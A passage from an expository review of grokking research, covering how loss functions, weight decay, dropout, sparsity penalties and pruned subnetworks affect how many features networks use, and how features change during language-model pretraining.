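With the exponential, a wrong answer's term is lost to rounding when the correct answer scores about 8 and the wrong one about −8. With StableMax, the scores have to reach about 2,900 and −2,900. The researchers trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With the usual loss, test accuracy stayed at chance. With StableMax, the networks grokked while their weight norm rose substantially.

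The second remedy removes the part of each update that only rescales the weights. If θ is the list of weights and g the gradient, the network trains on

$$g_\perp=g-\frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

Networks trained this way generalised almost as soon as they fitted the training data. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, again without weight decay.

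The only evidence about features is a plot of the output layer of an MLP that grokked with StableMax. The layer's weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed. Prieto and colleagues call this result "very superficial", and they don't count the frequencies or compare checkpoints. Still, it suggests that a network can come to rely on a few frequencies without a cleanup phase driven by weight decay.

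The plot shows only one layer, so it is weaker evidence of how many features the whole network uses. Doshi and colleagues found that networks without weight decay could generalise and still keep their memorising neurons, and the plot cannot rule that out here.

Removing weight decay also doesn't remove all pressure towards small weights. In many networks, including ReLU MLPs without bias terms, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps increasing the margin relative to the size of the weights. It therefore favours solutions that achieve a large margin with small weights, as weight decay does.

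### Dropout and L1 penalties

Nanda and colleagues also trained their transformer without weight decay, and it did not grok. It never relied on waves to answer its training examples, so the generalising solution apparently never formed. Rounding errors may be why it failed to grok. Prieto and colleagues trained a transformer of similar design, and it generalised without weight decay once they changed the updates.

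Nanda and colleagues then replaced weight decay with either an L1 penalty or dropout, using three random seeds for each setting. No network grokked with the L1 penalty. With dropout, all three networks grokked whether the chance of switching off a neuron was 20% or 50%.

They suggest that the wave solution needs a computation spread over many neurons, which weight decay and dropout both encourage. They think an L1 penalty makes the network sparser in neurons and therefore less sparse in frequencies. This is a guess, and there are simpler explanations. Prieto and colleagues point out that an L1 penalty pulls equally on every weight, whereas the growth in scores enlarges big weights the most, so the penalty may be too weak to stop that growth.

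The penalty may also have been far too strong. Nanda and colleagues multiplied it by 1, 10 or 100, and their transformer has roughly 227,000 weights. If the penalty was the sum of the weights' absolute values, an average absolute value of only 0.001 would add about 227 to the loss at the lowest setting, compared with a loss of 4.7 for random guessing. A network penalised that heavily would probably not learn even its training examples.

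The networks trained with dropout are more useful for the question of compactness, because they used the same method as those trained with weight decay but more frequencies:

| Regularisation | Networks | Frequencies used | Concentration of the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 21, of several designs | 2 to 5 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Dropout, 50% | 3 | 5 to 7 | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Dropout, 20% | 3 | 8 or 9 | 0.19 to 0.20 |

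The last column is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every frequency is equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate. Nanda and colleagues attribute the difference to dropout networks needing spare capacity, because any neuron may be missing, and suggest that these networks may also have needed more training. Too little training is a plausible explanation for the networks with 20% dropout, whose test loss was still between 0.2 and 0.45. It is less plausible for two of the networks with 50% dropout, which had a test loss below $10^{-8}$ and used six and seven frequencies, more than any network trained with weight decay.

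This is fairly direct evidence that the penalty affects how many features a generalising solution uses. There were only six dropout networks, but they had the same architecture and task as the main transformer, and all of them generalised.

### Penalties that match the target

An L1 penalty can lead to grokking in other networks. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained an MLP on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. It grokked whether they used weight decay, an L1 penalty or a nuclear-norm penalty. Under the L1 penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights rose even as the network generalised.

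They also prove a general result about timing. Suppose a network is trained with learning rate α to minimise its training error plus β times some penalty. If β is small, the network first fits the training data with weights close to their starting values. The training error then hardly changes while the penalty slowly moves the weights towards a solution that makes the penalty small. This second phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ). If that solution generalises, the result is grokking.

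The clearest demonstrations use targets whose structure the researchers chose. In one, the model has to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums of those numbers. Many lists fit the sums, so fitting them does not identify the right list. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1 and an L1 penalty strength (β) of 0.00001, the model soon fitted the sums but recovered the list only much later. The penalty moves each number by at most αβ, or one millionth, per step, so removing an error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 steps.

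In the other, the target was a 10 × 10 table of rank 2, so two directions are enough to describe it, and the model was trained on 70 measurements. With a nuclear-norm penalty, the model first fitted the measurements. The unneeded singular values then shrank to zero one by one, smallest first, until the model had recovered the table.

Weight decay failed on both tasks, and a smaller example shows why. Suppose the true weights are (0, 1), and the training data require only that $w_1+2w_2=2$. The true weights have the smallest sum of absolute values of any solution, 1, so an L1 penalty recovers them. Weight decay leads to (0.4, 0.8) instead, because the squares of those weights add up to 0.8 rather than 1. That solution fits the training data but fails on new inputs.

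The opposite happens when the true weights are spread out. In Musat's example of learning to add from 1 + 1 = 2, weight decay leads to the correct weights, (1, 1). An L1 penalty does not favour them over (0, 2), since both pairs add up to 2.

So a penalty on the number of parts helps when the right answer has few parts. The targets in these two tasks were sparse or low-rank by design, so the results cannot show that generalising solutions are compact in general. Modular addition is more informative because nobody built sparsity into it. All three penalties led to generalisation on that task, although Notsawo and colleagues note that networks trained with them have very different properties.

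The form of the network also matters. When the researchers wrote the list of 100 numbers as an element-by-element product of two or more lists, gradient descent from small starting values recovered the sparse target with no explicit penalty. From large starting values, a little weight decay produced grokking. Weight decay had failed on the plain list, but it worked once the model multiplied its weights together, much as weight decay on a product of two matrices acts like a nuclear-norm penalty.

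### Weight decay after grokking

Another approach is to train a network with weight decay until it groks, then change the decay. Schiffman did this with three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53, which began to generalise around epoch 800. He continued training to epoch 20,000 with the decay left on or switched off.

He counted directions that are both active and relevant to the outputs. Let H hold a layer's activations on a set of inputs, with the average subtracted, and let J hold the derivative of each output with respect to each activation. The singular value decomposition of $HJ^{\top}$ ranks directions by activation size and output sensitivity combined. A direction ranks low if its activations are large but don't affect the outputs, or if the outputs are sensitive to it but the activations never vary along it.

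Schiffman calls the leading directions a core if the network keeps its accuracy with only those directions (sufficiency) and its accuracy falls to near chance when they are removed (necessity).

With weight decay left on, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of directions sufficient for good accuracy stayed stable, but the number that had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance rose sharply. The network also gained frequencies until it used nearly all 26. With weight decay switched off, the core stayed small and the number of frequencies hardly changed.

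The two counts can differ because the frequencies can substitute for each other. Suppose any three frequencies are enough for correct answers, and each needs two directions. Then six directions are enough, however many frequencies the network has. A network with five frequencies fails once it loses three of them (six directions), while a network with all 26 fails only after losing 24 (48 directions). The second network uses many more features, but a search for the smallest working subset would find six directions in both.

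After grokking, weight decay made the network use more features than it needed, as the argument about the smallest squared norm predicts. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight decay removes whatever the network does not need.

The network without weight decay is harder to interpret. Its core may have stayed small because the compact solution is stable, or because the network had almost stopped learning. Schiffman notes that the loss is negligible by this stage, and the rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues describe could remove the remaining training signal. Training the network further without weight decay but with StableMax would help to tell these explanations apart.

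Mehendale and Chopra did not see the same growth. Their one-layer transformers also had weight decay throughout, but needed only 8 to 13 directions per matrix at the end of training. They may have stopped too early, since they trained for less than four times as long as their networks took to grok, while Schiffman trained for about 25 times as long as his took. The studies also differ in the number of layers and the method of counting directions, so it is unclear how common this growth is.

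Schiffman also argues that having many interchangeable frequencies makes a network grok sooner. He derives a formula for the delay between memorising and generalising for a modulus p:

$$\tau(p)=-\Omega\,\ln\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\right)$$

He fitted the two constants to experiments with 12 random seeds per modulus, which gave Ω of about 3,800 steps and $p_{\text{crit}}$ of about 21. With these values, the delay is about 9,300 steps for addition modulo 23, 1,900 modulo 53 and 780 modulo 113. Networks with a modulus of 17 or less did not grok within 50,000 steps, which also fits the formula.

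The fit is close, but if the share of pairs used for training is fixed, a larger modulus increases the number of training examples as well as the number of frequencies. A network learning addition modulo 113 then sees about 24 times as many examples as one learning addition modulo 23. The number of examples itself strongly affects generalisation. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 401, the networks generalised immediately with 20% of the pairs but never with 10%. Varying the modulus while holding the number of training examples constant would better test whether extra frequencies speed up grokking.

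### The same features from different starting weights

*Grokking vs. Learning* tests whether networks that grok end up different from networks that learn steadily. The researchers trained MLPs with 512 ReLU neurons on 70% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. They multiplied the starting weights by a constant to control how long test accuracy lagged behind training accuracy. The networks grokked when the multiplier was above about 0.4, while with smaller multipliers test accuracy rose soon after training accuracy. The data, architecture and weight decay were the same in both cases.

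Both kinds of network learned neurons that were each tuned to a single frequency, with similar mean inverse participation ratios (0.43 and 0.53), and the researchers conclude that the features are the same. That conclusion is reasonable for the type of feature, but the results don't show that the two networks used the same number of frequencies.

To measure compactness, the researchers deleted a growing fraction of the smallest weights in each layer and recorded the test accuracy. If a is the average accuracy over all fractions from 0 to 1, the compressibility is

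$$c=\frac{1}{1-a}$$

A network that performs perfectly until it loses 80% of its weights, and then fails completely, has a = 0.8 and c = 5. This measure counts weights, not features, so two networks with the same frequencies can have very different values.

Compressibility hardly depended on the starting weights in the networks that grokked, but in those that learned steadily, it increased as the starting weights got smaller. The more compressible of these steady learners also ended with a higher training loss. In the most extreme case, compressibility reached 25, five times the highest value in the main experiments, and deleting 95% of the network's weights reduced its accuracy by only about 5%.

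The comparison is hard to interpret because the most compressible networks had ten times the weight decay of the others. They had also largely stopped using single-frequency neurons, and their mean inverse participation ratio had fallen by nearly a factor of ten, so they were not encoding the same features more efficiently. They were also close to failing, since networks with 30% more weight decay learned nothing.

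Even at the lower weight decay, the more compressible networks had neurons that were less well tuned to single frequencies. The effect also disappeared when the researchers raised the batch size from 64 examples to 200, and networks that grokked were then about as compressible and well tuned as those that learned steadily. In this experiment, differences in compactness therefore depended on details of training, and grokking did not produce the most compact networks.

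In the networks that grokked, compressibility peaked just after test accuracy rose, at 67% above its final value, then fell while the neurons became better tuned to their frequencies. A similar peak, 50% above the final value, appeared in the networks that learned steadily, so the peak is not specific to grokking. Pruning a network only at the peak would lead researchers to overestimate how compact the final solution is.

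The researchers also estimated the local learning coefficient for every network and found no relationship between it and compressibility. This is surprising, because one would expect a network with a low coefficient to tolerate losing many small weights. Bereska and colleagues did find a close correlation between the coefficient and the number of effective features, though only over a single run. The two results are compatible, since one concerns weights and the other activations, and they mean that a network can be simpler by one of these measures without being more compact by another.

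The results differed on a second task, in which the researchers trained small image networks to tell ordered grids of spins from disordered ones. Networks that grokked and networks that learned steadily both relied on the energy of the grid, and their compressibility had no clear relationship with their starting weights.

### Starting with a sparse subnetwork

If sparsity helps a network to generalise, a network that is sparse from the start should grok sooner. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested this on addition modulo 67 with a network of 48 hidden neurons. They trained the network until it grokked, deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. They then retrained this subnetwork.

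The subnetwork generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data. Its weights became periodic much earlier, within about 2,000 epochs. When the researchers took the subnetwork from a checkpoint before the full network had generalised, it did not generalise fully. The delay before generalising was shortest when they deleted 70% of the weights, and the network could not generalise when they deleted 90%.

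They then tested whether the subnetwork generalised faster simply because its weights had a smaller norm or because it was sparse. Full networks with their starting weights scaled down to match the subnetwork's norm took much longer to generalise than the subnetwork did. To test sparsity, they trained equally sparse subnetworks whose connections they had chosen before training, either at random or by one of three standard pruning methods. None of the three methods produced a network that generalised faster than the full one, and some did worse than random pruning.

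Sparsity alone therefore didn't speed up grokking, and neither did capping a network's rank. The speed depended on which connections the network kept. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that grokking is a search for a good structure. However, their successful subnetworks came from a network that had already found the solution, so the choice of connections carried information about that solution. The experiment shows that this information is useful, but not that a network must become sparse to generalise.

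Another experiment started from a network that had memorised its training data. Its weights stayed fixed, and training only determined which connections to remove. Test accuracy rose from 68% at epoch 600 to 92% at epoch 2,000. With ordinary training and weight decay, it was 53% at epoch 600 but reached 100% by epoch 1,400.

The method uses the training labels to choose the connections, so it is itself a form of learning, and the result does not show that the generalising solution was already present inside the memorising one. Earlier work that Minegishi and colleagues cite found well-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much the memorising stage contributed.

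They also report that a good subnetwork can generalise without weight decay. They think weight decay helps the full network mainly because it helps training find the right connections. This fits the StableMax result, which also shows that weight decay is not the only way to reach the solution.

### Architecture and depth

The number of directions in a generalising network differs greatly between architectures, but the time to grok may not. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, March 2026) compared a one-layer transformer with a four-layer MLP on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. All five networks of each kind grokked. The average delay was 50,800 steps for the transformers and 45,600 for the MLPs, although the transformers varied about four times as much from run to run.

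An earlier comparison by the same researchers had suggested that transformers took more than twice as long, which they now attribute mostly to poorly chosen settings. They describe the new settings as matched, but each architecture had a different optimiser, learning rate and amount of weight decay that suited it. The similar delays could be a coincidence of those settings.

Manir and Rupa also conclude that deeper networks need extra stabilisation to grok. In one experiment, four of five MLPs with two layers grokked, none of five with four layers did, and three of five with eight layers did. Only the eight-layer networks had residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. But depth alone does not explain why the four-layer networks failed, because the four-layer MLPs in the comparison with transformers all grokked without residual connections. Those MLPs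 were wider than the ones that failed, and were trained with a quarter of the weight decay and a higher learning rate.

The effect of the activation function also depended on the training settings. With the stronger weight decay, two of the five four-layer ReLU networks grokked, and none of the five GELU networks did. With the weaker decay and the other changes, all ten grokked, and the GELU networks did so about four times faster.

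These experiments measure delay but not compactness. Counting the features in Manir and Rupa's networks would show whether networks with equal delays can differ in compactness as much as Mehendale and Chopra's transformers differ from their MLPs.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prieto and colleagues | The loss, with no weight decay | A few frequencies dominated the output layer | The weight norm rose instead of falling |
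| Nanda and colleagues | Dropout instead of weight decay | The wave method | Frequencies rose from 2–5 to 5–9 |
| Notsawo and colleagues | The type of penalty | Grokking on modular addition | Weight decay failed on the plain sparse and low-rank targets |
| Schiffman | Weight decay on or off after grokking | The number of directions sufficient for the task | With decay on, the core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions |
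| *Grokking vs. Learning* | The size of the starting weights | Single-frequency neurons, except in the most compressible networks | The share of weights the network could lose |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Which connections the network started with | The share of connections removed | The delay before generalisation |
| Manir and Rupa | Transformer or MLP, each with its own settings | The average delay, roughly | How much the delay varied between runs |

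## Evidence from image and language models

Addition and parity have exact rules that a network can carry out with a few waves or neurons. Nobody knows a similarly short rule for recognising a handwritten digit or predicting the next word, so a generalising solution to these tasks may need many features. Researchers have tracked sparsity in image networks and features in language models, but no study appears to have counted the features that either kind uses before and after grokking.

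### Inactive neurons and handwritten digits

The claim that sparsity tracks grokking on real images comes from Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*. Golechha trained a three-layer ReLU network, 200 neurons wide, on 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits. The starting weights were eight times the usual size, which delays generalisation. Activation sparsity, the average share of neurons that are inactive on an input, levelled off just before test accuracy began to rise. Golechha concluded that activation sparsity follows grokking more closely than the weight norm does, but supported this with plots rather than correlation coefficients.

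In a second run, Golechha added a small reward for larger weights. The weight norm then rose throughout training, but the network still grokked and sparsity levelled off at the same stage. Shrinking activations are therefore unlikely to explain the inactive neurons.

The timing of the change in sparsity weakens the case that the generalising solution uses fewer neurons. If sparsity stops changing just before test accuracy rises, the network switched neurons off while it was still only memorising. There was also no negative control.

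Prakash and Martin used nearly the same network without weight decay and trained it 100 times as long. Its test accuracy peaked and later collapsed. The collapsed network is an unusual negative control because it has the same architecture and training data as the generalising one and differs mainly in how long it was trained.

Activation sparsity did not distinguish a network that still generalised from one that had collapsed. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, which extends the same work, sparsity had a similar value at the peak of test accuracy and at the bottom of the collapse. The small dip in sparsity around the peak did not distinguish them either, because Prakash and Martin saw a similar dip in a run with weight decay, where test accuracy slipped slightly and then held steady.

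Prakash and Martin also measured how strongly a few directions dominate each weight matrix. In the upper tail of the distribution, the number of squared singular values near a size λ falls roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, so a lower α means a few directions are far stronger than the rest. The average α was 4.0 before the network grokked, 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. The weights therefore became more concentrated as the network learned to generalise, and even more so as it lost that ability. They treat values below 2 as a sign of overfitting, and here the average was below 2 only after the collapse. But when *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* repeated the experiment with a transformer on modular addition, α rose during the collapse.

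The same paper examined the pattern that the strongest direction in the first layer responds to. This pattern was noise before grokking, a smooth ring at peak accuracy and a shape resembling an 8 after the collapse. The researchers interpret the last pattern as a sign that the network is storing particular training images. If they are right, a network can end up with more inactive neurons and more concentrated weights because it has gone back to memorising.

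Sparsity rose in the digit network without weight decay, so something else must have made the neurons inactive. In Hutchison and Yevick's Ising experiments, sparsity did not change without weight decay, but that run also started with weights of the usual size. The digit network started with large weights, so the size of the starting weights may have mattered more than weight decay. The comparison is loose because one study counted small weights and the other counted inactive neurons.

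All of these results concern per-input sparsity. None of the digit studies reports how many neurons the network uses over all images.

### Features during language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Several studies have tracked features during pretraining, mostly in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints.

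Studies of language models agree that features formed early in training tend to respond to particular tokens and later ones to broader concepts. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of autoencoders on Pythia-410M, starting each one from the autoencoder for the previous checkpoint. They tracked each feature's formation by taking the 25 inputs that activate it most at the end of training and measuring how similar the model's activations on those inputs were at earlier checkpoints. For most features, the similarity rose gradually. Features for single tokens were often present before training, because a random network already gives the same token similar activations.

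Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, found a similar order in a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on English and Japanese. At intermediate checkpoints, such as step 10,000 of about 988,000, more features responded to only one language, while later more responded to the same meaning in both.

Other studies use crosscoders, which share one set of latents across all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied them to Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. Some features existed in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and, once formed, usually remained for more than 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features).

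New features also keep appearing after a model seems to have learned a skill. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Pythia-1B passed 90% accuracy by 4 billion tokens of training and stayed level. But many of the features that mattered most for the task at 286 billion tokens had mattered little at 4 billion, including one for prepositions.

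Bayazit and colleagues found something closer to compression in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B. They listed the ten most important features for agreement in each of six languages. The lists overlapped more at the end of training than at an earlier checkpoint with similar accuracy, especially for languages in the Latin script. More overlap means fewer distinct features in total across the same languages. Hindi and Arabic shared less, and most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

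| Study | Models | Checkpoints | Latents available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-410M; others from 124M to 1.4B parameters | A series from the start to the end of training | The same number throughout |
| Inaba and colleagues | llm-jp-3-1.8B | 6, from step 10 to step 988,240 | 32,768, with 32 active per input |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, BLOOM-1B | 4 per model, compared two or three at a time | 16,384 |
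| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 98,304 and 32,768 |

### Why the number of features stays open

The researchers chose the numbers in the last column of the table, so these numbers are not findings about the models. Inaba and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, which also fix the number of active latents per input, so their results describe how the kinds of feature change within that total.

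They also trained a new autoencoder at each checkpoint, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular feature appeared or vanished. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders varied more than those with an L1 penalty.

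Crosscoders avoid the matching problem, but the share of features that appear to be lost can depend on which checkpoints are included. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a shared dictionary to the output weights of four language models, the weights that turn the last layer's activations into a score for each token. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, but this share dropped to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. Almost all of the apparent loss therefore depended on checkpoints close to the random start. Similarly, the decay of random initial weights lowers effective rank in small networks. The pattern also differed between models, with nearly all features persisting in Pythia-6.9B and most emerging late in OLMo-2-7B.

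Ge and colleagues come closest to measuring a total. They calculated how much of the layer's space each feature has to itself and added up the results. A feature perpendicular to all others counts as one dimension, and two equally strong features pointing in opposite directions count as half a dimension each. During pretraining, the sum fell and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. The share was smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which they attribute to the smaller dictionary, so the sum can't be treated as a property of the model alone.

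Even an exact count of the whole model's features would not show whether it uses fewer features for each skill, because pretraining teaches many skills at once. Suppose the skills share no features, and by one checkpoint a model has learned 10 skills that use 50 features each, or 500 in all. By a later checkpoint, those skills use only 10 features each, and the model has learned 90 more skills that also use 10 each. The total has doubled to 1,000, although each original skill uses a fifth as many features as before.

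Pretraining also rarely repeats data, so a language model may never build a memorising solution for a given skill, leaving nothing for a more compact solution to replace.

There is also no single onset at which to compare checkpoints, even for one skill. By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still no better than chance. A feature count taken when the answers become correct might therefore come well after the model has learned the underlying distinction. He and colleagues also trained three models of 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output weights were updated. Raising that speed 16-fold moved the typical feature's peak from step 128 to step 32, while the final losses stayed within 0.06 of each other.

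### Counting the features behind one skill

Counting only the features that one skill uses avoids the problem of the growing total. Ge and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement and two other tasks by removing features in order of importance. Removing a few tens of features was enough to destroy performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it. However, they ranked features by average importance over all checkpoints, so the experiment does not give the smallest sufficient set at each checkpoint.

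The study of output weights found an even smaller set of features. Removing eight features lowered Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 90% to 49%, about chance level, and keeping only those eight gave 94%. Removing eight comparable features chosen at random left accuracy at 93%. But the researchers decided in advance to test eight, and they combined activations from step 1,000 with a reconstruction of the final output weights. The result shows that a few features can determine a grammatical choice, but it doesn't show whether the number of features involved fell during training.

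Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for delayed generalisation in individual grammatical skills. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and the same sentence with "sketches". A model was right on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

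Instead of the usual split into training and test data, they searched the training text for the phrase that decides each pair, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". Pairs whose phrase appeared in the text served as the training set, and the rest served as the test set. On five types of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models usually reached 80% accuracy on the training set 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on the test set.

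This delay is weaker than in grokking on modular addition. The models had seen the same grammatical rules in other sentences, and accuracy on the second group was often already rising when the first group reached 80%. Phrases that occur in the text probably contain more common words, which could make those pairs easier. The researchers compared their split with 1,000 random ones, which rules out group size as the cause, but not word frequency. They also kept only types of grammar with a statistically significant delay, so the study shows that such delays occur, but not how common they are.

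They then subtracted the activations for the incorrect sentence in each pair from those for the correct one, and calculated the effective rank of these differences. This rank was higher after the models had generalised than at step 100 for all five types of grammar. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, by contrast, the effective rank of a weight matrix fell by about 60% during grokking.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the average difference before calculating the rank. If a model represented correct grammar as one direction, equally strong in every pair, this step would remove that direction. The rank would then measure only how the pairs differ from one another, which depends partly on their words. A model that learns to distinguish more words could therefore have a higher rank without using more features for grammar.

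The average difference became better at separating correct from incorrect sentences for most of the five types, as one would expect if a shared grammatical direction was forming while everything else grew more varied.

Step 100 is also a poor baseline, since the models had barely started to learn. A better comparison would use the 27 of the benchmark's 67 types of grammar on which the model never reached 80% accuracy. If the rank rose just as much for those, the rise would be unrelated to generalising.

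### How far the small-task results extend

The evidence that networks use fewer features after they grok comes from small tasks, mostly modular addition and parity, and there is no good reason yet to assume the same for image or language models. On handwritten digits, more neurons became inactive as the network grokked, but the trend continued when the network stopped generalising. In language models, no measurement shows the number of features for one skill falling as the model generalises, mostly because nobody has made the right measurement. The lack of such a result is therefore not evidence that the number doesn't fall.

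The small tasks give a reason to look for a drop in the number of features in image and language models, since one rule can replace many separate features. The shared features in BLOOM-1B fit that idea. But the size of the drop should depend on the task. A model that has learned to recognise digits may still need features for many styles of handwriting.

A direct test would be to train a small language model on a limited set of sentences until it had memorised them, then keep training until it could handle new sentences of the same kind. At each checkpoint, researchers would rank the features again and find the smallest set that preserves the model's outputs on a fixed group of sentences. As a negative control, they would train a second model on the same sentences with randomly assigned verb forms.
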